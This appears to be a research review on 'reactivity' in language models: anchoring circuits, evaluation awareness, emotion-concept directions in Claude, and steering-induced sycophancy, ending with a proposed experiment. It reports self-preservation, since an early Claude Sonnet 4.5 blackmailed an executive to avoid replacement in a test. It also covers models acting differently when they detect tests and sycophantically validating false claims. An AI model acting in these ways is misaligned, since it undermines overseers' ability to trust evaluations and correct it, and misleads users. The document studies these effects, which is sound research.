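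The same researchers disrupted Llama-3.1-8B's computation and then restored activations one place at a time. Restoring activations at the anchor, or at the words "higher" and "lower", made a difference only before the middle layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow. But they traced only ten questions, and the result may reflect how any information moves through a model. Once information about the number 2,500 has reached later tokens, changing the activations at the number itself can no longer affect them, even if the anchor influences the answer in the final layers. Owusu and colleagues also found early routes in Llama, but in Qwen they found them in the middle and later layers.

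Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used a method that needs no access to a model's activations. It removes parts of the prompt in every possible combination and averages the anchor's effect on the log-probability of each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. In six small models, higher anchors generally raised the estimates, but the anchor's average contribution often changed in the opposite direction, especially in GPT-Neo-125M. The two can differ because an anchor could make every percentage more or less probable by the same factor, which would change its average contribution without moving the estimate. The method therefore doesn't identify the cause of the shift, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

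### Is it human anchoring?

Psychologists don't agree on a single cause of anchoring in people either. On one account, people start from the anchor and adjust towards a plausible answer, but stop too soon. Huang, Bie and colleagues describe another account, the selective accessibility model, in which asking whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords brings to mind facts that fit a large number, and those facts then influence the estimate. This model explains anchoring by comparison questions better than anchoring by numbers from a slot machine, because seeing a number on a slot machine gives people no reason to think about fjords.

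A model that simply matched a number in its prompt to one of the options would fit neither account. But the second account has a testable counterpart in models. If a high anchor makes facts about long, jagged coastlines more active, and suppressing those facts lowers the estimate, the model's mechanism resembles the one proposed for people. The circuit studies didn't test this. Models that reason in writing could also adjust step by step from an anchor. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where the anchor had little effect, but this doesn't show whether ignoring the anchor caused the better answers.

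### Signs of a test

The closest equivalent of measurement reactivity in a language model is a change in behaviour because the model recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways to measure it. A model shows unprompted awareness when it mentions a test in its reasoning or reply without being asked about it. It shows prompted awareness when it can tell tests from ordinary use if asked. Neither is reactivity, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

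The difference matters when researchers compare models. Suppose a newer model attacks less than an older one in a simulated security test, and more often labels the situation a test. It may have attacked less because it recognised the test, which would be reactivity. Or its training may have made it both better behaved and more likely to suspect a test. To find out which, researchers would have to reduce the suspicion without changing the task and see whether attacks became more common.

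Several groups have looked for evaluation awareness in activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends this to 35 open-weight models from seven families. The best layer for the probe was usually just before the middle of the network. The highest score, .86, came from Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smaller models in common use, so the probe may be detecting something simpler than an understanding of what a test is.

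Earlier experiments support that suspicion. Devbunova's probe misclassified ordinary requests in multiple-choice format as tests, and Noël's directions changed greatly with prompt wording. Larger models may differ, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that they rely less on format and more on context. If so, results from small models would be a poor guide to why a much larger model says it is being tested.

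Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it also don't always occur together. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the strength of the internal signal did not necessarily predict whether a model would mention a test, although steering along the probe's direction changed how often several models mentioned one. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering changed behaviour only when it was strong and spread over several layers. These results resemble those for confidence, where a model's activations can contain information that its words don't express. Training a model to stop mentioning tests might therefore not stop it from reacting to them.

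In the AISI case study, some tasks look like tests because they are so unusual, such as those that give a model a chance to cause serious harm. If the same tasks came up in ordinary use, they would presumably look like tests there too. The model's behaviour in the test would then still be a fair guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, so a reaction to the task is less of a problem for researchers than a reaction to the test's format.

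### Emotion concepts in Claude

Some evidence on emotional reactivity comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and affect what it does. They asked Claude to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. The resulting directions responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the direction for "afraid" became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number in the message changed.

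Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether these directions affect Claude's preferences. Claude chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from earning someone's trust to defrauding elderly people. The researchers used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of score that ranks chess players by their results against each other. They then split the activities in half and had Claude choose again, adding an emotion direction wherever the prompt described an activity from the first half.

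Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions the researchers tried, each emotion's effect correlated .85 with how well its activation had predicted Claude's preferences before any steering. A general disturbance could hardly explain that, because we would not expect it to raise scores for some emotions and lower them for others in the predicted order.

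The directions have causal effects, but they may not represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method can't distinguish an emotion from the kind of situation that usually goes with it. In the preference experiment, adding "hostile" to a description of formatting tables might lead Claude to treat the task as a hostile act. The task's lower score would then reflect a change in how Claude understood the task, not in how it reacted to it.

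The comparison with people is also incomplete because human emotional reactivity includes how long a response lasts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or next piece of text. They found no lasting activity resembling a mood, though Claude can attend to earlier tokens and may keep track of emotions that way. They stress that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

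### Does emotion drive sycophancy?

The emotion directions may link two forms of reactivity. Sofroniew and colleagues report that they influence both Claude's preferences and its sycophancy. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, also describes a test in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Steering it towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it.

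*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the work on sycophancy in Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a combination of "happy", "loving" and "proud" made both models validate users' false or questionable claims more often. To test whether this happened because positive emotion brings a wish for approval with it, the researchers built a second direction from approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Steering towards this direction alone raised sycophancy from about 20 to 80 per cent in Qwen and from about 17 to 62 per cent in Gemma.

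The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of .74 in Qwen, so the researchers removed from each the part it shared with the other. The positive-emotion direction still raised sycophancy after this change, but the approval-seeking direction did not. In Qwen, the approval-seeking direction had raised the rate by about 60 percentage points from the original 20 per cent. Removing the shared part eliminated that increase and left the rate at about 18 per cent, which is barely below the original, although the post describes the result as a reversal.

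A single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged both the warmth of the replies and their sycophancy, so it may have confused the two. Steering with what remained of the approval-seeking direction kept the replies warm without making them more sycophantic, which is evidence against this. Something like "positive emotion" may therefore be a better label for the cause than "people-pleasing", although people-pleasing sounds like the natural explanation for a person who always agrees. As the post acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show that models use these directions when they are sycophantic without steering.

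### Four reactions in one model

No one seems to have compared reactions to anchors, user pressure, tests and emotion within one model. The studies of emotion and sycophancy come closest, but they cover only two of the four. CogBias steered each family of biases with the directions for the other families, but random directions worked nearly as well.

Llama-3.1-8B would be a convenient model for such an experiment. Researchers have already used it to study praise, both kinds of agreement, factual and opinion sycophancy, anchoring circuits and probes for tests, so only the emotion directions would still need to be found. Its main drawback is that it reacts rather weakly to irrelevant numbers.

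The experiment could use one set of questions throughout, such as the one whose answer is 27 days, with the same nine options. Only the sentence before the question would change:

| Reaction | Added sentence | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A slot machine stopped on 49 | A slot machine stopped on XX |
| User pressure | The user is sure that the answer is 49 | The user has no idea what the answer is |
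| Test | The question comes from a benchmark for AI models | The question comes from a reader's letter |
| Emotion | The user is desperate and may lose their job | The user is relaxed and mildly curious |

The last two sentences don't suggest a number, so researchers couldn't measure movement towards an anchor in all four cases. They could instead add up how much the probabilities of the nine options change:

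reaction = ½ × sum of |probability with the added sentence − probability with the control|

If the probability of 27 falls from .60 to .40, the probability of 49 rises from .10 to .30, and all other probabilities stay the same, the reaction is ½ × (.20 + .20) = .20.

The researchers would use half of the questions to find a direction for each reaction. On the other half, they would subtract one direction at a time, measure all four reactions, and compare the results with those for random directions. If reactivity is one mechanism, subtracting any of the four directions should weaken every reaction. If the model is matching numbers in the prompt to the options, subtracting the direction for anchors should weaken the reaction to user pressure, and vice versa, because both sentences contain 49, but the other two reactions should not change. If a social mechanism is at work, subtracting the direction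 for user pressure should weaken the reaction to emotion, and vice versa, but there should be no such effect between either of them and the slot machine.

The comparison would also have to account for the model's confidence. When the correct option has only a small lead, almost any added sentence can change the answer, so all four reactions would be strongest on the same questions even if they were otherwise unrelated. The researchers should therefore compare questions on which the model's first choice has a similar lead, and add a fifth intervention that increases the lead directly. If that intervention weakened all four reactions while each of the other directions weakened only its own reaction, the reactions would have uncertainty about the answer in common. Teaching the model more facts would then make it less reactive in all four ways, but only on questions about those facts.
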